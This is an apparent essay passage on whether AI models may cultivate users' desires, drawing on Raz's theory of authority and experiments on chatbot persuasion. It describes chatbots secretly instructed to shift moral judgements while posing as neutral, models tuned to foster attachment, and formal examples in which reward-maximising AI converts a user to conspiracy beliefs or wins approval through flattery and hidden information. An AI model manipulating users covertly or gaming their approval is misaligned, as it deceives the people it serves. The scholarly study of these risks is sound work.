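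Wall replies to the charge of insult by arguing that we can be wrong about justice just as we can be wrong about the good. When a state enforces a sound but disputed law about property, it presumes that the citizens who oppose the law are mistaken, and nobody takes this to deny their equal status. Wall sees no reason to treat support for valuable pursuits differently. He also distinguishes respecting a person from respecting her views. People can revise their views, so a state that openly gives its reasons for favouring a sound ideal addresses citizens as rational agents.

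Richard Arneson's *Liberal neutrality on the good* starts from the idea that neutrality extends religious tolerance to every dispute about the good life. According to Mang, Arneson and Joseph Raz both hold that promoting a doctrine need not be disrespectful if the doctrine is true. A realist can reasonably believe this, but it is hard to use as a rule, because religious persecutors also thought their doctrines were true. A government that is mistaken about the good life will conclude that it may promote its view, just as a government that is right will.

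The asymmetry objection therefore succeeds against anyone who thinks disagreement alone makes a view unfit to act on. But a more practical difference remains, which is that only some questions need a common answer. Two neighbours can live by different views of music, but someone has to settle who owns the fence between them because they cannot live under different laws about it. Perfectionists can point out that a state must still decide what its schools teach and which arts it funds, and in those cases there may be no neutral choice, but nothing forces a common decision about how Mara spends her evenings.

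### Improving character with drugs

Moral bioenhancement, a proposal debated in bioethics, is a test case for neutrality. It would use drugs, implants or genetic engineering to change people's dispositions directly so that they behave more morally. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that it may be urgently needed to prevent catastrophic climate change and the use of weapons of mass destruction. Sparrow replies that bioenhancement would have to be universal to achieve those aims, because would-be terrorists are unlikely to volunteer, and people who ignore the climate could keep benefiting from everyone else's restraint. He suggests this might mean putting drugs in the drinking water.

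The state would then have to decide what a better person is like. Sparrow accepts that nearly everyone condemns murder, rape and torture, and that altruism and a sense of justice sound uncontroversial. But some cultures admire rugged independence and others compassion, and even people who value both altruism and justice may disagree about how to balance them. A stronger concern for everyone might make it harder to meet special obligations to one's family or fellow believers. It might also unsettle a monk otherwise at peace with a life of contemplation in an unjust world. Sparrow concludes that any actual programme would commit the state to a contested perfectionism.

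Sparrow also worries about who would run moral bioenhancement. In a companion paper, *Better living through chemistry*, he argues that a technology for shaping people's dispositions is much more likely to serve bad ends than good ones. Even if the enhancement failed, rulers could claim that it had made them morally superior. In *The Possible Effects of Moral Bioenhancement*, Ram-Tiktin rejects Sparrow's conclusion that the project would necessarily involve contested perfectionism and might justify political privileges for the enhanced.

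Huang, in *Who's afraid of Perfectionist Moral Enhancement?*, objects that Sparrow's argument would also count against compulsory schooling, which is not neutral either. Adults reward small children with sweets and praise for being honest and kind, and a school that teaches pupils to think for themselves promotes autonomy, which some traditions value less than obedience. Sparrow grants that his criticism would also apply to a society-wide programme of moral education. Huang takes this as a reason to look for a better objection, since few people want to abolish moral education.

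Huang instead asks how "thick" a view of the good is, meaning how much it assumes and how many other views it excludes. The view that people need close relationships is thin. The Confucian ideal of filial piety is thicker, because it tells people to keep deferring to their parents even after the parents ignore their advice. Huang thinks a state may promote only the thinnest views, which help people develop and pursue their own ideas of a good life.

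The method used to pursue a thin aim can also make it thicker. Increasing altruism looks like a thin aim, but oxytocin, one drug proposed for the purpose, seems to increase altruism mainly towards members of one's own group, which many moral traditions would not count as an improvement. An AI system would face the same problem. "Friendship is good" is a thin view, but to act on it an assistant has to decide whether to remind Mara of her quartet, her cousins or the church she left.

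Huang also draws on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's comparison of upbringing with genetic design. Parents shape a child before she can object, but she can later argue with what they taught her and revise it. A person whose parents had chosen her genes might have no such chance. Huang therefore wants a teacher who tells the story of the Good Samaritan to include stories about altruism from other cultures. By this test, open argument with Mara is like schooling, and an undisclosed change to millions of feeds is closer to a drug in the water.

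### Whether a wiser AI would have authority

Raz has the best-known theory of when anyone may tell other people what to do. In *The Problem of Authority*, he describes the problem as how subjecting one person's will to another's could ever be justified. He answers that an authority must serve the people it directs. Under his normal justification thesis, an authority is legitimate when a person would act better on the reasons she already has by following its directives than by working things out for herself. *The Service Conception* (Kirby 2017) sets out two further conditions: the authority must base its directives on those reasons, and getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for oneself.

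If Mara's assistant knows the tax rules far better than she does, she will probably do better by claiming the deductions it tells her to claim than by guessing. Few people see such choices as a form of self-expression. The assistant could therefore qualify as an authority about her taxes, and perhaps about many other things as its knowledge grew.

Realism could greatly extend an assistant's claim to authority. Kirby points out that Raz is a realist about reasons, so a person can have a reason to do something without believing that she does. If friendship is objectively good, Mara may already have a reason to ring her friends, and an assistant that told her to would serve that reason even though she disagrees. Limiting the assistant to "reasons she already has" therefore protects her less than it seems to.

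Two other parts of Raz's theory protect her better. First, because he values autonomy, he thinks people often have reason to make certain choices for themselves, even if they make them less well, and how Mara spends her evenings is that kind of choice. Second, he says in his later work that an authority must be knowable, so that people can form reliable beliefs about whether it is legitimate. Mara can have an accountant check her tax return, but a claim to know which life is best for her is much harder to check. Her own later satisfaction is poor evidence if the assistant helped to produce it. Placani argues in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* that the knowability requirement causes problems for Raz's whole theory.

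Kirby thinks Raz must choose whether an authority has power over a person only if she believes it meets the conditions. If she must believe this, following the authority is compatible with relying on her own judgement, but a government can't have authority over citizens who reject its view of the good. If she need not, a perfectionist government can have such authority, but citizens no longer rely on their own judgement in obeying it. With the belief requirement, an AI assistant would have authority only over people who have good grounds to trust it. Without the requirement, a sufficiently wise AI would be allowed to direct people who had never accepted its guidance.

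Many critics think the theory justifies too much. *The Limits of Razian Authority* discusses Scott Hershovitz's objection that Raz's thesis cannot deny legitimacy to a rational and expert dictator, and considers the objection strong. A dictator might run the economy better than any parliament, but citizens could still complain that they had no say. Similarly, a very knowledgeable AI's knowledge would be a good reason to consult it, but would not show that anyone had put it in charge.

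### Commands to act and changes of desire

Even a legitimate authority in Raz's sense has authority over what people do. *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* (Cyr, 2019) distinguishes practical authority, which gives people reasons to act, from theoretical authority, which gives them reasons to believe. *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* (Star and Delmas) also defines practical authority by its relation to action. A practical authority's directive replaces a person's own weighing of the reasons. A driver who stops at a red light on an empty road need not want to stop or think stopping is sensible.

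If the assistant had authority over Mara's evenings, it could tell her to practise on Thursdays, and she could obey while longing to play her game. It could not tell her to love the violin, because she cannot start loving something on command. Authority over her acts therefore doesn't include authority over her desires. Secretly retuning her feed does not exercise authority, because it gives her no directive to follow or refuse.

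The assistant could influence Mara's desires indirectly in two ways. It might tell her to attend six rehearsals because it expects her to enjoy them by the sixth. If she has accepted its guidance and knows the purpose, this is like taking a coach's advice about training, and Raz's conditions could be met. Or the assistant might be a theoretical authority, whose statement that friendship is worth having gives her some reason to believe it. Her desires may then change along with her belief, but the assistant has only informed her, as an expert might, and she remains entitled to think it is wrong.

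Some philosophers would ask whether a language model can exercise authority at all. Rabanos and Spaić (2026), in *The Death of the Legal Author*, note that on the usual view, which follows Raz, an authority issues directives intending people to treat them as reasons. They think language models have no intentions, but argue that a text can be law without any intention behind it. In November 2023, a councilman in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre revealed that ChatGPT had written the whole of an act adopted by the council, using a 49-word prompt. He had hidden this from his colleagues, saying they would not even have voted on the act had they known. ChatGPT supplied the wording, but the act became law because the council passed it. Similarly, if Mara's assistant has any authority over her, the likely source is her own acceptance or an institution such as her employer, rather than the quality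 of its advice.

### States, companies and chosen assistants

Most arguments for neutrality concern the state, which people cannot easily leave and which enforces its decisions. Even a free public concert relies on compulsory taxes. An assistant that Mara picked from a dozen and can delete has no such power over her. If she wants a Catholic assistant, or one that nags her about her violin, neutrality gives nobody a reason to stop her. The version of neutrality that lets an authority promote the good only with the consent of those subject to it is hard for a state to satisfy, because it can hardly get every citizen's consent, but an assistant with one user needs only hers. This is one attraction of designs in which the user authorises any change to her desires.

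Someone who downloads an assistant to manage her calendar has not consented to let it educate her desires. Even if she does consent, she is free to change her mind only if leaving is practical. Leaving may be hard if the assistant holds ten years of her messages, and switching may make little difference if most of its rivals rely on the same underlying model. A state or a school can also require people to use an assistant, and the arguments about states then apply in full.

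Companies can also gain something like a state's influence without having its powers. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that private companies now set norms for speech and visibility on a massive scale, often outside the institutions whose authority the public recognises. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) asks on what basis AI laboratories could consider themselves democratically authorised to develop such disruptive technology. A company might answer that its users chose its product, which is true and matters for each user, but this is a weaker answer to people who never used the product and live among millions who did.

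Ronald Dworkin thought everyone has a right to an ethical environment that results from the separate decisions of millions of people, rather than one that a political majority imposes. Wall doubts that this broad a right exists, and thinks people's rights to make the important decisions in their lives are enough. Dworkin worried about majorities, but one company's decision about what its assistant should encourage could, without anyone having voted for it, affect as many people as a law.

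Companies sometimes compare their products with trusted professionals. Patients let doctors guide them without checking every decision, and a doctor may rightly try to make a patient want to stop smoking. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) attributes this trust to empirical checks on what doctors do, good reasons to trust them, and interests that doctors and patients share. It argues that these conditions are often missing when public and private bodies exercise power through computer systems. A company that earns more when Mara talks to its assistant for longer does not clearly share her interest in seeing her friends. Until someone outside the company can check what the assistant encourages and whether users are better off for it, she has less reason to let it guide her desires than to let her doctor do so.

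## AI's measured influence on values and proposals for directing it

The argument for cultivation assumes that an AI can tell what is good for a person and can shift her desires towards it. Recent experiments show that chatbots can change what people think about moral and political questions, sometimes for weeks. There is less evidence that they can change what people desire. None of the experiments tests whether an AI can tell what is good for anyone, because the researchers chose any direction in which a chatbot pushed people.

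### A chatbot that pushed both ways

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong. Participants read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. For each one, they rated how immoral the act was from 1 to 9, talked with a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. In four of the conversations, the chatbot discussed the act and had secret instructions to change the participant's rating. In the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

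The chatbot tried to lower first ratings above 5 by bringing up things like the wrongdoer's motives and the pressure of the situation, and to raise those below 5 by stressing foreseeable harm or the duties of the wrongdoer's role. If the first rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. It was instructed to present itself as neutral and never reveal which way it was trying to move the rating.

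Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the acts again. The averages below come from the 26 of them whom the chatbot had pushed in opposite directions on different acts.

| | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards a stricter judgement | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Pushed towards a more lenient one | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| No persuasion | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

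Among all 47, the lenient ratings fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the further change was too small to distinguish from chance. Participants found the persuading chatbot no more convincing than the other one and liked it about as much. Teng and colleagues infer that participants were unaware of the influence, but this inference is shaky because a chat about cats offers little to be convinced of. The persuading chatbot had only weak and inconsistent effects on how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoers. The study's title refers to moral values, but the change was in people's ratings of a few particular acts.

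The sample was small and consisted mostly of students. A rival explanation for the result is regression to the mean, the tendency for someone who gives an unusually high or low rating to give a less extreme one the next time. Because the chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, this tendency would look just like persuasion. Teng and colleagues say they have excluded it by comparing the persuaded ratings with unpersuaded ones that also started high or low. The unpersuaded ratings did not change over the five minutes of a chat, so regression does not explain the immediate shift. The two-week result is less secure, because unpersuaded ratings that started above 5 had also fallen by then. Part of the lasting move towards leniency might therefore have happened without the chatbot.

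The experiment also had no chatbot that discussed the act without taking a side. A balanced conversation might also moderate extreme ratings by reminding people of considerations they had overlooked.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, avoided the problem of regression by choosing the direction of influence at random. They built two chatbots, one that reasoned from moral rules and a utilitarian one that favoured whichever action does the most good overall. First, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed every dilemma with one of the chatbots and judged it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone again. Each chatbot strengthened its own kind of reasoning in its users and left the other kind roughly unchanged. The two groups differed by 0.9 standard deviations or more on both kinds of reasoning right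 after the conversations, and by 0.5 to 0.7 two weeks later. Lyu and colleagues take this to suggest that people had internalised the principles. Participants could also have remembered the arguments about those 20 dilemmas, though in a second experiment the shifts carried over to opinions about social and political policies.

Both studies matter to the argument for cultivation because the same method changed people's views in opposite directions. Suppose one of Teng's participants rated the teacher with the ruler at 3 and another at 7. The chatbot would have argued for severity with the first and leniency with the second. If the right answer is 5, both may have moved closer to it, but only by luck, since the chatbot's instructions depended only on their first answers. Lyu's two chatbots defended rival moral theories, of which at most one is true, and both won people over. A developer therefore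 cannot treat a user's change of mind as evidence that the assistant has found something good for the user.

### What the larger studies measured

Some of the change in such experiments may be noise. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in later sessions. With no AI trying to persuade them, people changed their answer to the same pair between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Some seemed to consider fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. One person's changed answer is therefore weak evidence about her values. Noise cannot easily explain Lyu's results, though, because it would not move two randomly chosen groups in opposite directions.

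The largest recent study concerns political attitudes. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader. The AI shifted ratings 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did; the debaters included four world champions. Many of the debaters later practised against the same AI, but it remained more persuasive than they were.

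The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. An assistant that argues so well should seldom need hidden means, which is good news for anyone who wants assistants to use open argument. But Mara could hardly check 294 words of claims at the pace of a conversation, and she might find it harder to judge an honest argument from her assistant than the same argument from a friend.

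In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. A donation is better evidence of what someone desires than a rating is, but people can give more without wanting anything new. Someone who has always wanted hungry children to eat may give more only because she has learned that her money would help. In Stuart Russell's terms, this would be an update to her preferences rather than a change in them.

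*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came closest to measuring desire itself. The researchers adjusted the internal workings of a language model to make its behaviour more or less relationship-seeking. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked with a version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday, while another 1,506 talked with one once. The study drew on a distinction in psychology between liking something (enjoying it) and wanting it (being motivated to seek it out).

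In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the aloof ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people who used the relationship-seeking versions became more attached to them and more inclined to seek AI companionship. The month of conversations did not measurably improve their mental or social health. This resembles a very mild form of the drug Derek Parfit imagined, which creates a desire for the next dose but gives no pleasure.

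There is some evidence that an AI can make people want more AI. None of these experiments tested whether it can make people want to do things that take more effort than opening a chat window, such as practising the violin or seeing friends, or whether it can sustain such desires for years.

Kirk and colleagues also warn that developers usually train models on people's reactions to short conversations, and that these reactions overstate how engaging people will find a relationship-seeking model after a month. An assistant trained this way could learn to cultivate a desire for itself in users, even if no one intended it to.

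### Why influence cannot be zero

An AI can also shift people's values when its developers have told it not to take sides. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice on real dilemmas that other people had posted. One group read a fixed text of considerations that AI models had produced. The others talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, each instructed to help them think without recommending anything or advocating any values. Everyone then filled in a standard questionnaire about what matters to them.

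Compared with the readers, people who had talked with any of the three models gave more weight to personal interests relative to their ties to others. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, and most of it came from values such as achievement and power. The shift had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI. People's ratings of the models did not predict whose priorities would shift, so avoiding a model they distrusted would not have been enough to protect users.

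This effect is small and short-lived, but it is the only one of these results that concerns general values and that nobody was trying to produce. A conversation has to raise some considerations before others and spend more time on some. Someone deciding whether to take a better job in another city may hear both sides and still come away thinking mostly about her career, because the conversation spent more time on it. Even asking people what they value can change their answers, so an assistant that asks Mara whether she misses the violin has already influenced her a little, although asking is far better than not asking.

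Russell thought machines could not avoid changing people's preferences, and the experiment gives some measure of that effect. It also makes the ban on deliberate change harder to apply. Before the study, a developer whose model nudged people towards their own interests did so by accident, but one who has read it and changes nothing knows the likely effect. If she adjusts the model to cancel the shift, she is deliberately acting on people's values, though only to restore what they would otherwise have been. It is unclear what those values would have been, since Rahman and colleagues compared conversation to AI-written text, not to a life without AI.

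### Which of a person's preferences should count

If an AI will affect what people want, its designers have to decide which wants it should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, formalizes this problem. In the usual model of a learning machine, a single fixed function, R, scores whatever happens. The paper instead lets the function depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which the machine's actions can change. At step 0 the person scores events by R_θ₀, at step 1 by R_θ₁, and so on.

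In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob initially scores being shown them at −100, but once he believes, he scores each further exposure at +100. Leaving him alone scores 0. An AI that maximises the total of Bob's scores as he gives them will convert him, since the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 over three steps and +800 over ten. If the AI uses Bob's initial scores throughout, every exposure counts as −100 and it leaves him alone. But if Bob already believes when the AI arrives, the same rule makes it keep him a believer, and pull him back if he starts to doubt.

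Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI might pursue:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each moment | Rewards changing her early if the new wants are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person as she ends up | Rewards any influence that leaves her approving of it |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Can lock in her old preferences |
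| Natural-shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping her improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with her preferences kept on the course they would have taken without the AI | May leave the AI almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Still allows quick influence, such as clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
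| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every version of her that the AI could bring about | Often permits only inaction |

They compare the usual training of chatbots on human feedback to final reward, because people judge an answer after they have read it. A model can then score well by flattering people or hiding information from them. ParetoUD, one of their proposals, permits an influence only if no version of the person would rate the result worse than if the AI had done nothing. A reminder of a friend's birthday might pass this test, since Mara the player and Mara the violinist could both be glad of it. Getting her to give up the game would fail if the player rated the result even slightly worse than being left alone.

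A believer in objective value will be drawn to privileged reward, with the good life as the standard. Carroll and colleagues have no objection if the designer chooses the standard well, but they point out that choosing requires taking a moral position. Even if the standard is right, an AI that follows it can lead a person to abandon it. In an example they adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he lived it. If his ambition is the standard, the AI should push him into a life that destroys the ambition. On a hybrid theory of well-being, Derek would then not benefit from becoming a poet, because he would no longer want the life he had. A designer who held such a theory would have to score what Derek wants as well as what he does.

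Carroll and colleagues also observe that Bob's story can be retold with the same mathematics so that the influence looks desirable. For example, the −100 might come from a man who resents being taught to read, and the +100 from the same man once he loves books. The numbers are the same whether the influence comes from a teacher or a conspiracy theorist. A realist can say that the difference lies in what is true and worth wanting, while an anti-realist can say that it lies in what we, or Bob, would endorse. On either view, the designer has to use a standard from outside the model to distinguish the two cases.

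Carroll and colleagues leave open whether any single definition of the best behaviour is possible when preferences change. They are cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help each other acceptably without one.

### Effects on whole populations

Locking in old preferences may also make people worse off as society changes. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* models a person whose values drift towards whatever suits her social surroundings, while her assistant pulls her back towards its record of what she used to value. If the surroundings change at a steady speed v, her values end up trailing behind them by

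lag = v × (α + λ) / (λ × w),

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its record and w is how fast she learns from her surroundings. With the paper's standard settings of α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the lag is 40 times v. Without the assistant's pull it would be 20 times v, so the assistant doubles it. If the assistant updated its record completely at every step, the lag would be only 22 times v. The model treats a larger lag as a loss of welfare, so people do best when the assistant hardly pulls at all.

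Much of this follows from the model's assumptions. One is that a faithful assistant holds people back. Another is that welfare means having values that fit one's surroundings, so a girl who learns to accept a tradition that keeps her out of university counts as adapting well. The paper says it is not making ethical recommendations and accepts that resisting one's society can be a moral duty.

A realist might replace the model's changing surroundings with a fixed truth about the good life. Then v and the lag are both 0, so everyone in the model eventually comes to value what is good, and an assistant that favors past values only delays them. But this result depends on w being above zero, meaning that people learn from experience what is worth wanting. People who have learned to want little may not learn this.

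In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) study an AI that makes its users behave well without changing their desires. In their model, people meet in pairs, and each can cooperate or defect, which means taking advantage of the other. Suppose two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Some people are selfish. Others prefer to cooperate, but only with someone who will do the same, and nobody can tell which type anyone else is. If there are too few of these conditional cooperators, they all defect out of caution.

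A "moral AI" that acts for its user and cannot defect solves conditional cooperators' problem, because others can see that its user is committed to cooperating. But selfish people can see this too, so they take the payoff of 5 and earn more on average than conditional cooperators do. Ao and Wu assume that whichever type earns more becomes more common, so the population grows more selfish until nobody wants the moral AI.

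In this model, selfish people replace cooperative ones, but nobody's character changes. The model also leaves out Aristotle's idea that people who act justly come to enjoy it, which would work in the opposite direction. Ao and Wu find that if people can refuse to deal with anyone whose AI is free to defect, everyone may adopt the moral AI, and selfish people then gain no advantage. The model still suggests a risk in improving people one at a time. If Mara's assistant made her more generous and the people around her stayed as they were, she might end up worse off.

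### What current proposals would permit

Proposals for directing AI's influence differ mainly in who chooses the direction. *Positive Alignment*, whose contributors include people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposes that AI should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. The research it draws on counts health, life satisfaction, purpose, character and close relationships as parts of flourishing, much like an objective list. But the paper would let users and communities decide what flourishing means for them. It contrasts "consented guidance", in which people authorise a system to help align their actions with their higher goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals. Users could choose, for example, between an assistant that simply follows instructions and one that holds them to their long-term aims.

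Under this proposal, Mara's assistant could remind her to practise if she had asked it to, but could not secretly retune her feed. It is less clear what the assistant could do if she had never mentioned music. Helping her act on her existing goals would not cover that case, although the paper also rejects the view that an AI should satisfy preferences whether or not they are appropriate.

*Constructive Alignment* assumes that influence is unavoidable and sets limits on how a person's preferences may develop. It sorts these preferences into layers: passing wants, practical goals, longer commitments and abstract values. An assistant should promote the person's well-being as best it can, but only in ways that keep the layers reasonably consistent and that she would endorse in retrospect. Her beliefs should also stay well grounded, and the assistant should avoid manipulation and leave her able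 to cope with an uncertain future.

Two of these limits are weaker than they look. The consistency requirement measures how much the layers conflict over time, and Mara could reduce the conflict either by playing the violin again or by ceasing to care about it, as the fox in the fable does when he decides that the grapes are sour. The endorsement requirement, in the paper's formula, depends on whether she approves according to the preferences she has at the end. That is close to Carroll's final reward and has the same weakness, since the assistant may have produced the approval. The proposal therefore depends heavily on its limit on manipulation, which works only if someone can say what manipulation is.

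OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules for their models, which Ao and Wu describe as layered. Some rules in OpenAI's Model Spec bind both developers and users, who can customise the model's lower-level behaviour. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, nobody can waive the "hard constraints", but users and operators (the businesses that build products on Claude) can adjust other behaviour.

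A structure like this could suit cultivation that the user has authorised, if honesty were a fixed rule and coaching were an option she could turn on. It would matter a great deal that she, rather than the operator, controlled this option. If the makers of Mara's game ran her assistant, for example, they would have an obvious interest in what it taught her to enjoy.

### What people ask for

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries to an existing survey, which asked them to describe in their own words how an AI should behave. Of these people, 265 (18 per cent) rejected AI that tries to influence its users, and only 12 asked for it. Influence was the most disliked trait in the study. Some respondents wanted the AI to "leave the decision to the human", and others feared political or commercial bias.

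The figure is imprecise because it combines complaints about bias with objections to persuasion, and because two people sorting the same answers agreed only moderately. Respondents wrote only a few sentences off the top of their heads, and most did not raise the subject. A few wanted something close to cultivation without calling it influence. One asked for an AI that would always encourage people to care about others and about all life. People may object to being steered in general and still welcome help towards something they approve of.

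### Whether consent turns cultivation into service

Suppose Mara tells her assistant that she would like to want to play the violin again, and asks it to nag her. Since she already wants this change in her desires and consents to it, the assistant serves an existing preference by cultivating her desire to play. It need not believe that music is good for her, or that anything is good apart from what people want. A defender of the ban who makes an exception for changes that people request has no reason to object, and Russell's advice to learn people's preferences about how their preferences change supports the same conclusion.

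If a user asks an AI assistant to help her become a better person, her consent settles less than it would if she asked for a specific change. She has authorised it to try, but she hasn't said whether it should teach her patience, courage or a taste for chamber music, so it needs some view of what is better. It could ask her whom she admires and work from that, which would keep it close to her own values. If it relies on its developers' view of the good life, it is cultivating her in the full sense, with her permission, and she should know what that view is.

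Consent can also change over time. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that and order her a burger. Whichever instruction it follows, it will go against what Alice wanted at one of those times. After three weeks, Mara might similarly tell her assistant to stop nagging, either because she is tired that evening, as she foresaw, or because she has found that she doesn't enjoy the violin. The assistant may not be able to tell which. One solution is for her to agree at the start that an instruction to stop will take effect a day later. This protects her earlier wish somewhat from a bad mood and still leaves the final decision to her.

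The opposite problem is that the assistant's influence may keep her consenting. After a month she might trust it more than she should, and so renew its authority and extend it to her friendships and politics. Participants in Kirk's experiment became more inclined to seek AI companionship even as they found the relationship-seeking AI less engaging, so a wish to continue is poor evidence that continuing is good. She could decide about renewal after a break from the assistant, but the experiments suggest different lengths for that break. The shift Rahman and colleagues found had faded by the next task, while users of Lyu's chatbots still showed the effect after two weeks.

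Knowing about an influence does not always weaken it. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who wrote with a biased AI model moved towards its side of a debate, and warnings made no difference. Disclosure is still essential to consent, but Mara should not count on noticing when the assistant goes too far. She would do better to set limits beforehand, such as which subjects it may raise and how often. She could also limit the length of its replies. Hackenburg and colleagues found that making replies both shorter and slower removed the AI's advantage over the best human persuaders, although it remained as persuasive as they were.

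People trying to acquire a value they only half understand cannot set very precise limits on how they change. If Bill, Agnes Callard's newcomer to classical music, asked an assistant to help him love it, he would be agreeing to a change whose point he could not fully describe. The assistant might introduce him to the best music or to whatever earns its owner the most. Either would fulfill his request, and he might be equally grateful for either. His consent makes it permissible to teach him, but whether he gains as much as he hoped depends on how good the music is.
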